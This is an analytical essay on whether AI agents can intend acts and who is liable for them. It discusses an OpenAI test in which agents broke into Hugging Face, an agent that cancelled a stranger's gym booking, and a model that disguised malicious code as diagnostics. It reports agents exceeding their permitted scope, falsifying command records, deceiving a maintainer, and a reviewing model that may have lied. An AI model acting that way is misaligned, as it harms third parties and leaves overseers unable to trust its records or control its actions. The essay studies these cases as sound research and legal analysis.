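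Statements that excuse an agent are easier to dismiss as convenient stories than statements that incriminate it. "This is only a simulation" helps a model justify continuing with its task, whereas "This is out of scope" gives it no such help. Even so, a model might write that something is out of scope without the statement affecting what it does next.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were small experiments affecting the record of commands and their results, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. The tampering therefore casts more doubt on the record of what the agents did than on what they wrote about permission. METR's check on whether agents recognised the attack as out of scope covered at most 30 transcripts, drawn from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching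 for signs of intrusion, so it cannot establish what proportion of the 700 attackers knew.

METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not explicitly say that the code submission disguised as diagnostics was malicious and deceptive. METR worried that the resulting account was too charitable to the agents. If so, the analysis is more likely to have missed evidence of guilty knowledge than to have invented it, and it may also have missed evidence of malice.

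### Knowledge and malice

The evidence that some agents knew they lacked permission is strongest for Hugging Face. A number of them wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few recognised that the breach was real and affected somebody else's systems. The evidence does not show that all 700 knew. In the British test, Mythos 5 very likely knew that the maintainer would have refused the code if he had understood it, but it is uncertain whether it thought he was real. Opus 4.7 seems not to have known that its attack was unauthorised. Because the results differ so much across models and tests, they cannot establish what Bird's agent knew about the gym's waitlist.

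The evidence for malice is much weaker. Nothing in these investigations suggests that any agent wanted to cause harm for its own sake. At Hugging Face, the agents were seeking information, and the company's loss was of no use to them. The British case is harder because Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer into accepting code that would have harmed his project. If it believed that he and the project were real, it was willing to cause harm to finish its exercise.

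## Whether an AI system can intend an act or a harm

The organisations that investigated these incidents described what the agents wanted and were trying to do. Some experts think nobody should describe software this way. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI’s models didn’t go ‘rogue’ when they broke into Hugging Face*, "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent". If he is right, the agents did not meet even the weakest of the four conditions for hacking, because using a flaw requires meaning to do something.

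In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) began with three ways we speak of intention, and the messages from Bird's agent contain something that resembles each. The promise of a "dry-run approach" next time resembles an intention for the future. Sending the cancellation resembles an intentional action. The explanation that it was a test resembles an intention in acting, meaning the purpose of the action. Philosophers disagree about what unites the three, and whether an AI agent can have intentions depends on which account is right.

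### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. Someone who honestly answers "I didn't know I was" was not doing it intentionally. A person acting for a reason also knows what she is doing without having to work it out from watching herself. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, describes Anscombe's comparison of a shopper with a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

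Bird's agent had an answer to "Why?", since it volunteered that it had "tested this", but that may not have been its real reason. Talking to the model cannot settle the matter, because a true report of an internal state may read the same as an invented one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments that address this problem by planting the internal pattern for a known concept in a model and asking the model about its own state. In some scenarios, models noticed the planted concept and named it correctly. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but noticing a planted concept is much simpler than knowing why one cancelled a booking.

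A defender of Anscombe can reply that people also invent reasons for their actions, and that she was not asking for reports on hidden mental events. On this reading, intention depends on whether an agent's idea of what it is doing guides it as it acts. Reasoning that a model writes before an action is then better evidence of intention than an explanation it gives later. The public has such reasoning for the Hugging Face agents but not for Bird's.

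### Bratman and plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks of intentions as plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, he holds that an intention differs from even a very strong desire because it involves commitment. Someone who intends to fly to Sydney on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. She works out how to get to the airport, and she doesn't agree to have lunch in Melbourne that day.

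AI agents do much of this. They list the steps of a task and work through them, and the agents in OpenAI's test gave one another assignments. The promise of a dry run by Bird's agent is harder to classify. The agent had made a modest commitment if it saved a note that would change how it handled the next flaw it found. If nothing carried over to later tasks, the promise was not an intention in Bratman's sense.

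One objection is that people do many things intentionally without planning them, such as waving to a friend. An agent that cancelled a booking on the spur of the moment might still have done it on purpose. Bratman accepts that people can do something intentionally without having an intention to do that very thing, and gives separate conditions for such cases. His critics answer that he then no longer explains what intentions and intentional actions have in common.

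Bratman's account defines an intention by its role, so a plan in a model's written reasoning functions as an intention if it shapes the later steps and the agent doesn't keep reopening the question. This is a good reply to a sceptic who objects that the plan is only text. The philosopher Iwan Williams, a guest on AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, has looked inside the models for representations with a similar role, which direct what a model does and are distinct from its beliefs.

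### Dennett and prediction

Daniel Dennett required less in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he argued that a system has beliefs and intentions if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as though it has them. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can best predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will protect its queen, because working out the moves from its circuits is impractical.

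Experts often predict AI agents' behavior in this way. NYU professor Justin Cappos expects models to pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless they have been trained otherwise, according to the university's *What Went Wrong*. Antonino Vaccaro, a professor of business ethics, says in Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) that AI models don't form intentions but follow objectives that developers or users set. But on Dennett's account, a system that follows an objective flexibly enough, finding new methods when old ones fail, does have intentions.

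The usual objection is that this view applies too broadly, since even a thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room to be warm. Dennett answered that this description of a thermostat is unnecessary, because anyone who knows how the switch works can predict it just as well without mentioning wants. With an AI agent, however, knowing its goal is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

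It can be hard to tell which goal an agent has, though. There is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The paper tested a language model on navigating a grid to a target. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the task but stayed steady when the researchers changed the grid in ways that left the difficulty the same. This is roughly what one would expect if it were trying to reach the target. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also favor starting from behavior. They think methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model are too fragile to answer the question on their own.

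### Understanding and consciousness

Other philosophers think a system could do all of this and still intend nothing. John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a related argument about language models, which he describes as mappings, learned from data, from inputs to probabilities of outputs. He says any meaning in those outputs comes from people, as a road sign's meaning comes from the people who put it up and read it. In his view, moral responsibility requires an agent that has thoughts with meaning of their own, makes commitments, and regards its actions as its own.

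One problem with this argument is that a complete description of a mechanism doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it. A full account of someone's neurons might not mention intentions either. The comparison with a road sign is also weaker for an agent than for a chatbot, because a sign does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas Bird's agent sent the cancellation without anyone first interpreting its words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of how an internal state comes to represent something. Some of these theories require only that the state carry information about the thing or mirror its structure.

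Keshet could reply that representing the world is not the same as committing oneself to an action and owning it. Such commitment and ownership seem a reasonable requirement for moral responsibility, but they are too strong a requirement for intent to act. A toddler who takes a biscuit means to take it, even though few people would hold her morally responsible.

A stricter view is that only conscious beings can intend anything. Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, but recent research makes the question harder to dismiss. Anthropic researchers have argued that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace", a structure that one leading theory associates with consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, respond in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language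 Models*. But it isn't obvious why intent to act should require consciousness. People change gear or scratch an itch on purpose while thinking about something else, although a defender of the view can reply that they could become aware of what they are doing at any moment.

Only the views that require consciousness, or a kind of understanding that models lack, clearly support Hulme. On Dennett's account, and probably on Bratman's, agents that work through a long task intend many of the things they do. On Anscombe's account, whether they intend them depends on how well they know what they are doing.

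### A test for intended outcomes

An agent can intend an act without intending all its outcomes. Computer scientists have proposed tests for telling intended outcomes from unintended ones. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome.

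To make this exact, they assume that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the results it expects to like best on average. Suppose the agent did *a* when it could have done *a′*. Take an outcome O, which may also be a set of several outcomes, and imagine that O was going to turn out just as *a* would have made it, even if the agent did *a′*. The agent did *a* in order to affect O if

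EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O as *a* would have made it)

and no smaller part of O is enough to satisfy this. In other words, with O guaranteed, the agent would have no reason left to prefer *a*.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would not light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will.

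Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the 2018 definition, under which the intended result is the best one the agent thinks possible. They imagine a video app that is rewarded whenever a user keeps watching, and its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with a video playing. The app cannot make anyone fall asleep. Yet under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to keep watching only in cases where the user falls asleep, and not when it keeps them watching with addictive videos. Their definition counts only results that the agent believes it can influence.

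Both tests depend on what the agent believes. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for part of its exercise, so it could intend to break into that company's systems without intending to attack an outsider.

### The stranger's loss as a means, a side effect or the result of a trial

Descriptions of the cancellation imply different intentions. Axios presents it as a step toward moving Bird up the list, and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that it "achieved the task the user requested". The agent's own message, which Schneier quotes, calls it a test.

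To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose whatever the agent was after is worth 10 to it, and the effort of sending the request subtracts 1. Cancelling is then worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. To apply the test, imagine the stranger had already decided to drop out of the waitlist.

If the agent wanted to move Bird up, it could now do nothing and get the full 10, since he would move up anyway. It would have no reason to cancel, so it intended the stranger to lose the place. Suppose instead that the agent was sure the flaw existed and wanted proof to show Bird. The stranger's departure would not prove the flaw existed, so the agent would still want to send a cancellation. In that case, it foresaw the loss as a side effect but did not intend it. In a genuine trial, where the agent sent the request to find out whether the system would accept it, the agent would not have intended the loss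 either, and might not have expected it.

| What the agent was after | Cancelling | Doing nothing | Doing nothing if the stranger was leaving anyway | Did it intend the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Bird up (loss as a means) | 9 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Proof of a flaw it was sure of (loss as a side effect) | 9 | 0 | 0 | No, but it foresaw the loss |
| Finding out whether there was a flaw (loss as the result of a trial) | 9 | 0 | 0 | No, and it may not have expected the loss |

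The difference between a side effect and the result of trying something out matters in law. Lawyers sometimes count a result as indirectly intended if the person was almost certain it would follow. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even if he would be delighted to see them survive. By this test, an agent indirectly intended the stranger's loss if it was sure the cancellation would work, but not if it expected a refusal.

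The agent may also have wanted both to test the system and to move Bird up. If each was worth 10, cancelling was worth 19 after subtracting the effort of sending the request. If only one outcome were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, so the agent would still cancel. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 20, so the agent would not cancel. The agent therefore acted for the sake of both and intended the loss as well as the discovery. If moving Bird up was worth only 0.5, less than the effort of sending the request, it was a bonus that the agent did not intend.

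Sending one more request takes software very little effort, so an agent that cared even slightly about Bird's position would probably count as intending the removal, even if it was also running a test. The choice of person is weak evidence that it did care, because removing somebody behind Bird, if there was anybody, would have revealed the same flaw without helping him. But the first name on a list is also an obvious one to try.

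Even if the agent removed the stranger as a means, it may not have intended harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar question using a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it around a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit the man, because that stops it. If the causal model treats being hit and dying as separate events, she doesn't intend his death, because his death does nothing to save the five. If the model treats them as a single event, she intends his death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single event is the right model for someone who cannot even imagine the man surviving.

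At the gym, Bird moved up because the stranger was removed from the waitlist. Whether the stranger then missed the class made no difference to Bird. An agent that wanted to move Bird up therefore intended the lost place but not the missed class. But losing a place on a waitlist is already a small harm, so the agent intended harm as a means, even without spite, if it was trying to move Bird up, but not if it was only running a test.

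### Testing for intention by changing the situation

Nobody can look up how much Bird's agent values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test that uses only behavior. An observer guarantees that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does. If the agent then changes its behavior, that outcome was at least part of its reason for the original behavior.

They apply this to experiments with a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. Researchers had trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin in front of the system, it ignored the coin and kept running right, so it had never been trying to get the coin. A system trained with coins in varied places did go after them.

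Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get him help. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first worked toward "monkey" as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

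The test can mislead because a change meant to guarantee an outcome may also change what the model recognises or gives weight to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the word "C-4" made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm.

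Researchers could run a similar test on the cancellation in a simulated gym like Aikido's. They would give the agent the same tools and messages but put Bird at the top of the waitlist from the start. If the agent still removed strangers, it would not be doing so to move him up. If it stopped, moving him up was probably part of the reason. They would need many runs because a model's behavior varies between identical runs. The results would show how such agents usually behave, rather than what Bird's agent was doing that day.

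### Foreseen harm and the word "intentionally"

Ordinary speakers do not follow these tests when a side effect is bad. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, the chairman hears that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead, and the harm follows. Of the people given this story, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% said he had helped the environment intentionally.

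The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and by Ward and colleagues' test he intends neither result. Some philosophers conclude that the idea of doing something intentionally includes a moral judgment. Others think people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him.

Philosophers have found a similar pattern in their own judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping. He poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them. If this is right, people can do harm intentionally without intending it, and an argument about whether an agent "meant" some harm may depend on whether "meant" is taken as "did intentionally" or "intended".

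People seem willing to judge machines much as they judge human beings. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a human being, a company or a robot knowingly risks serious harm. Participants attributed similar degrees of recklessness and desire to do harm to all three. Unlike Knobe's experiment, the study did not compare harmful side effects with helpful ones. But its results make it likely that many people would say Bird's agent intentionally deprived the stranger of a place if they thought it had foreseen the loss, even if it did not aim to cause it.

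### Whether the agents "went rogue"

In July and August 2026, experts argued over whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that they had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told Live Science that several such incidents were "software optimization gone wrong". He compared the models to a literal-minded intern who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet faster. Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, told Live Science it was like asking a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open. If the dog runs to the park for the easiest ball, he said, nobody would say it had gone rogue.

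Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" does fit if it means behaving far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. Others think "only pursuing its objective" is no defense. Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world to get the material. The maximiser never replaces its objective with one of its own, so by Buckley's standard it hasn't gone rogue either. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, writing, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" Misalignment means that an AI system's goals or behavior differ from what people want.

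Much of this dispute is about words. Buckley and Hobbhahn both think that the agents did not develop a malicious agenda, and they disagree only on whether "rogue" requires one. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and calls the Hugging Face case mere misbehavior. Häggström accepts nearly everything in the article that quotes Buckley, but objects that readers will wrongly take "didn't go rogue" to mean "nothing to worry about". The term "misalignment" avoids some of this confusion because it doesn't suggest malice. The Australian Signals Directorate cited the gym case as an example of "goal misalignment", and the security analyst Rich Mogull, in SmartBrief's *Escape from AI*, called the Hugging Face break-in "a textbook alignment failure" of "the boring kind".

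Woodward is factually wrong about whether the agents did what OpenAI asked. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and Hobbhahn was right that hacking another company was not an acceptable way to do the task. Alexander concedes too much when he accepts that the AI was in some sense "only doing what it was told", though he wrote before METR's report came out.

Buckley's comparison to a dog fails for a related reason. The dog doesn't know that the park is off limits, whereas some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. Agha's comparison to an intern is better, but it doesn't support the view that the models have no intentions. An intern who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet does it on purpose, even if he has no ill will toward anyone.

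Buckley and Alexander also differ over the agents' goals. Buckley sees only the objective the testers set. Alexander thinks training on coding, hacking and games gives models goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make them more successful in general. These views lead to different predictions about what an agent will do once it has achieved the testers' objective.

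The Hugging Face agents came close to testing this by accident. They already had the flags when they attacked, but they expected the scorer to reject them. By Ward and colleagues' reasoning, getting the flags cannot have been the agents' whole aim. Most of the agents seem to have wanted a passing score. That goal is narrower than any in Alexander's list beyond the first level, but it is not quite the task that OpenAI set. Researchers would need other experiments to find out whether the agents also wanted to become more capable in general, such as guaranteeing agents a pass and recording whether they still try to gain access to more systems.

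In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio objects to talk of AI minds in general. He points out that hundreds of agents running on the same model are not hundreds of independent minds, so it isn't surprising that they all took similar approaches. He also emphasises OpenAI's decisions to remove safeguards, set impossible exercises and leave a route to the internet, and worries that the word "rogue" hides them. Those decisions help explain the attack, but they don't show that the agents had no intentions. An employee who fakes figures to meet an impossible quota still does so on purpose, even though the employer shares the blame for setting the quota and never checking the work.

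Salvaggio would answer that an employee has a mind and a model only continues text. More transcripts would not resolve that disagreement, because Salvaggio and a follower of Dennett could agree about every command the agents sent and what the agents would do next, and still disagree about whether the agents intended any of it.

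## Who answers for an unauthorised act by an AI agent

"The AI hacked it" can mean that an AI system caused a break-in, that it carried out the break-in as an agent, or that it is to blame. A flooded flat illustrates the difference. If a pipe freezes and bursts, the frost causes the flood but is not an agent. If a six-year-old blocks the drain and runs the taps to see how high the water will go, she floods the flat on purpose, though few people would blame her as they would an adult. An adult lodger who does the same thing out of spite also acts on purpose, and is to blame.

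Bird's agent caused the cancellation at the gym by sending the request. Whether it also acted as an agent in the philosophical sense depends on which theory of intention is right. Neither is enough for blame, which on most views requires someone who can understand why an act is wrong and answer for it.

Even if the agent were to blame, Bird and the companies involved might share the blame, as an employer can for an employee's fraud.

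### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can predict its behavior and control it. A manufacturer describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is at fault.

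This arrangement works only if somebody can describe the behavior in advance. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted, and people build such machines to find solutions nobody programmed. Matthias concluded that for a growing number of acts, nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thought society could either stop using the machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional concepts could not close.

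A common reply is that people still control the decision to deploy the system. Someone who sets off fireworks in a dry field is hardly excused because she couldn't predict which patch of grass would catch fire. Similarly, on this view, people could be responsible for deploying an agent that removes the first person on a waitlist, even if they didn't foresee that act. It would be enough that they knew agents sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for and deployed one without sensible precautions.

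The reply covers only unreasonable risks. If everyone took proper care and an agent still broke into a system, nobody would be to blame. The same is true of ordinary accidents, such as a well-maintained brake failing, and few people think those reveal a gap in our idea of responsibility. But a failed brake does nothing that would be a crime if a person did it. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot causes serious harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and may find nobody suitable. He argued that compensating the victim would not satisfy them and that they might turn on a scapegoat.

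Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because it depends on how people choose to design machines and divide duties, and nobody has to accept a machine that no human can answer for. This reply is strong when one company builds, runs and supervises the system, as OpenAI did in its tests, but harder to apply when several parties each have partial control. The agent at the gym depended on a chain of models, tools and services. According to The Next Web, the Australian Signals Directorate warned in 2026 that accountability gets harder when a decision passes through such a chain.

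### Negligence

Much of civil law does not require intent. To win a negligence case, a person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. The court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. California's general rule, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" as well as for their wilful acts.

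Matthias's argument has less force in law than in moral philosophy, because courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact events that led to it.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a cancellation takes 5 cents' worth of a user's time, that one unapproved cancellation in fifty removes a stranger's booking, and that a lost booking costs the stranger $10. The expected loss is 20 cents, so the agent should ask. If the mistake happened only once in a thousand cancellations, the expected loss would be 1 cent, and asking every time would not be worth it. Courts seldom have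 such figures, but Victoria, where the gym is, has a statute that tells them to weigh much the same things, along with the social value of the activity.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the injured person has to prove that a product had a defect and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. The defect may be a flaw in the design or a missing warning.

People are already bringing such claims against AI companies. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in California, the plaintiff accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of defective design and failure to warn. He brings each claim under both strict liability and negligence, so he could still win on negligence if the court finds that the software is not a product.

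That argument matters because strict liability traditionally applies to products but not to services, and AI software resembles both. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses the problem through *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother's product claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, settles the point by counting software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

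Strict liability mostly covers physical injury and damaged property, so a stranger who lost a place in a pilates class would get little from it.

### Acting through an innocent agent

If someone uses an innocent person to carry out a crime, criminal law treats the one who used her as the offender. The person who physically commits the act might be innocent because she is a small child or doesn't know what is going on.

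In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held the mother guilty of murder. She had intended the death and started the events that led to it, though it did not happen in the way she had planned.

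The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that courts could treat an AI system as an innocent agent in some cases. Australia's version of the innocent agent doctrine covers the conduct of "another person", which excludes software. But courts may not need the doctrine, because a person who commits a crime with software has used a tool. Morris, for example, was convicted even though he was not at the keyboard of every computer his program entered. Either way, the prosecution must prove that the human had the state of mind the offence requires.

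So the doctrine would cover a user who told an agent to break into a rival's email, even if the agent chose the method and did not know it was wrong. It would not cover Bird on the known facts. But he would have had little basis for blaming the software if he had read the agent's message about the missing check and then told it to remove the two people still ahead of him. He would then have known what the agent was going to do and that the bookings were not his.

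### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, addresses the cases that innocent agency does not cover. Liability in many areas of law, including crime and defamation, depends on what somebody intended or knew. In their view, AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. If the law keeps requiring intent, companies could escape liability by handing work to software.

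Ayres and Balkin propose treating an AI program as a risky agent that acts on behalf of people, and judging those people by objective standards. The law can sometimes presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and sometimes require reasonable care or impose strict liability. The program itself never pays or goes to prison, so in practice these standards apply to whoever designs, deploys or uses it. Ayres and Balkin also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

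The proposal holds even if AI agents can form intentions. An agent that intended every step of a break-in would still have no money or legal personality, so the victim would have to seek compensation from someone else.

Presuming that a user intended whatever his agent might foreseeably do is less suitable for criminal punishment than for compensation. Under that presumption, a court could convict Bird of knowingly removing a stranger he had never thought about from a class. It would be tolerable to make him pay for the stranger's lost class on that basis, but not to give him a criminal record.

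### Four parties at the gym

Hayden Delaney, a technology and privacy partner at the law firm Thomsons, told Australia's ABC that "software is not a legal person" and that "only a legal person can be liable at law". The Next Web reports that he said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the operator of the vulnerable system. He called this an "unknown area of liability in Australia", but thought existing law might already apply to anyone who had been reckless, or to a company whose service was faulty. Much would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place "in trade or commerce".

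The table sets out what a court would want to know about each of them.

| Party | Negligence | Product liability | Innocent agency | Ayres and Balkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, the user | Should he have limited the agent's actions or insisted on approving them? | None, as he supplied no product | Did he mean the agent to remove someone, or know that it would? | Would he be liable if a human assistant had done this for him? |
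| Makers of OpenClaw | Was it careless to let the agent make irreversible changes without approval? | Was that a design defect, and did they supply the software commercially? | Did they mean people to use it for unauthorised changes? | Did they reduce the risk as far as was reasonable? |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Did it take reasonable care in training, testing and warnings? | Is the model a product, and was it defective? | Did it mean the model to make unauthorised changes? | Did it reduce the risk as far as was reasonable? |
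| Booking company | Was it careless to leave out the check on cancellations? | Was the software it supplied to the gym defective? | None, as it did not set the agent to work | Little to add, as it did not use the agent |

The case against Bird depends partly on whether the cancellation came before or after his question, which is unsettled. Florian Roth pointed out that the gym offered no legitimate way to the top of the waitlist. If the cancellation came after the question, a court could therefore find it foreseeable that an agent trying to help would look for an illegitimate way. But "no" was a safe and obvious answer, and a human assistant would probably have given it. If the cancellation came first, Bird could have been careless only in how he set up the agent.

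OpenClaw's makers could have required approval before the agent changed anything it could not restore. Other companies sell this kind of protection, including Arcade, whose software sits outside the agent and checks each request against the user's permissions. An injured person could use such products as evidence that a safer design was feasible. But OpenClaw is free software, so a claim that requires supply "in trade or commerce" might fail.

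OpenClaw is not Anthropic's product, but Anthropic evidently knew that people were using Claude with it, because it cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April over the cost of running it. Aikido's experiment with a simulated gym suggests that testing before release could have revealed that the model would get around a booking limit. The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the removal of a stranger.

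The booking company may have the weakest excuse of the four. Omitting the check is a well-known mistake that is simple to fix, and the programmers had included the check elsewhere. Graham Barlow of TechRadar thinks the system should never have been so easy to break. The other three could still be liable, since a court can divide liability among several careless parties. A company can therefore be the victim of a hack and still owe something to the people whose bookings it failed to protect.

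Nobody is likely to sue over a place on a waitlist, and the stranger might struggle to prove a loss that the law compensates. There is probably no criminal offender, because on the known facts no human knew about the cancellation until the agent reported it. The gym case therefore has the kind of responsibility gap Danaher describes, though it is small enough that few people would mind the lack of a culprit.

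### The first suit over Hugging Face

The gap would matter more at Hugging Face, and lawyers are now testing whether civil law can close it. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

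LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. According to Counsel Stack's text of the Act, one offence covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant", which covers malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

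Section 502 lets the owner of a computer sue for losses, but Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law. The plaintiff must have suffered a loss itself, and LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

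That is a lesser injury than having one's servers broken into, but it may be enough to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the time did not go into preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably question whether LASST's briefings qualify.

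The group is seeking an injunction. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident", said the company had responded to it, and described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

### The defense that California has barred

OpenAI cannot defend itself against a civil claim under California law by arguing that its agents acted on their own. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The provision began as AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

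The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. It cited a Canadian case in which a company tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed the discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

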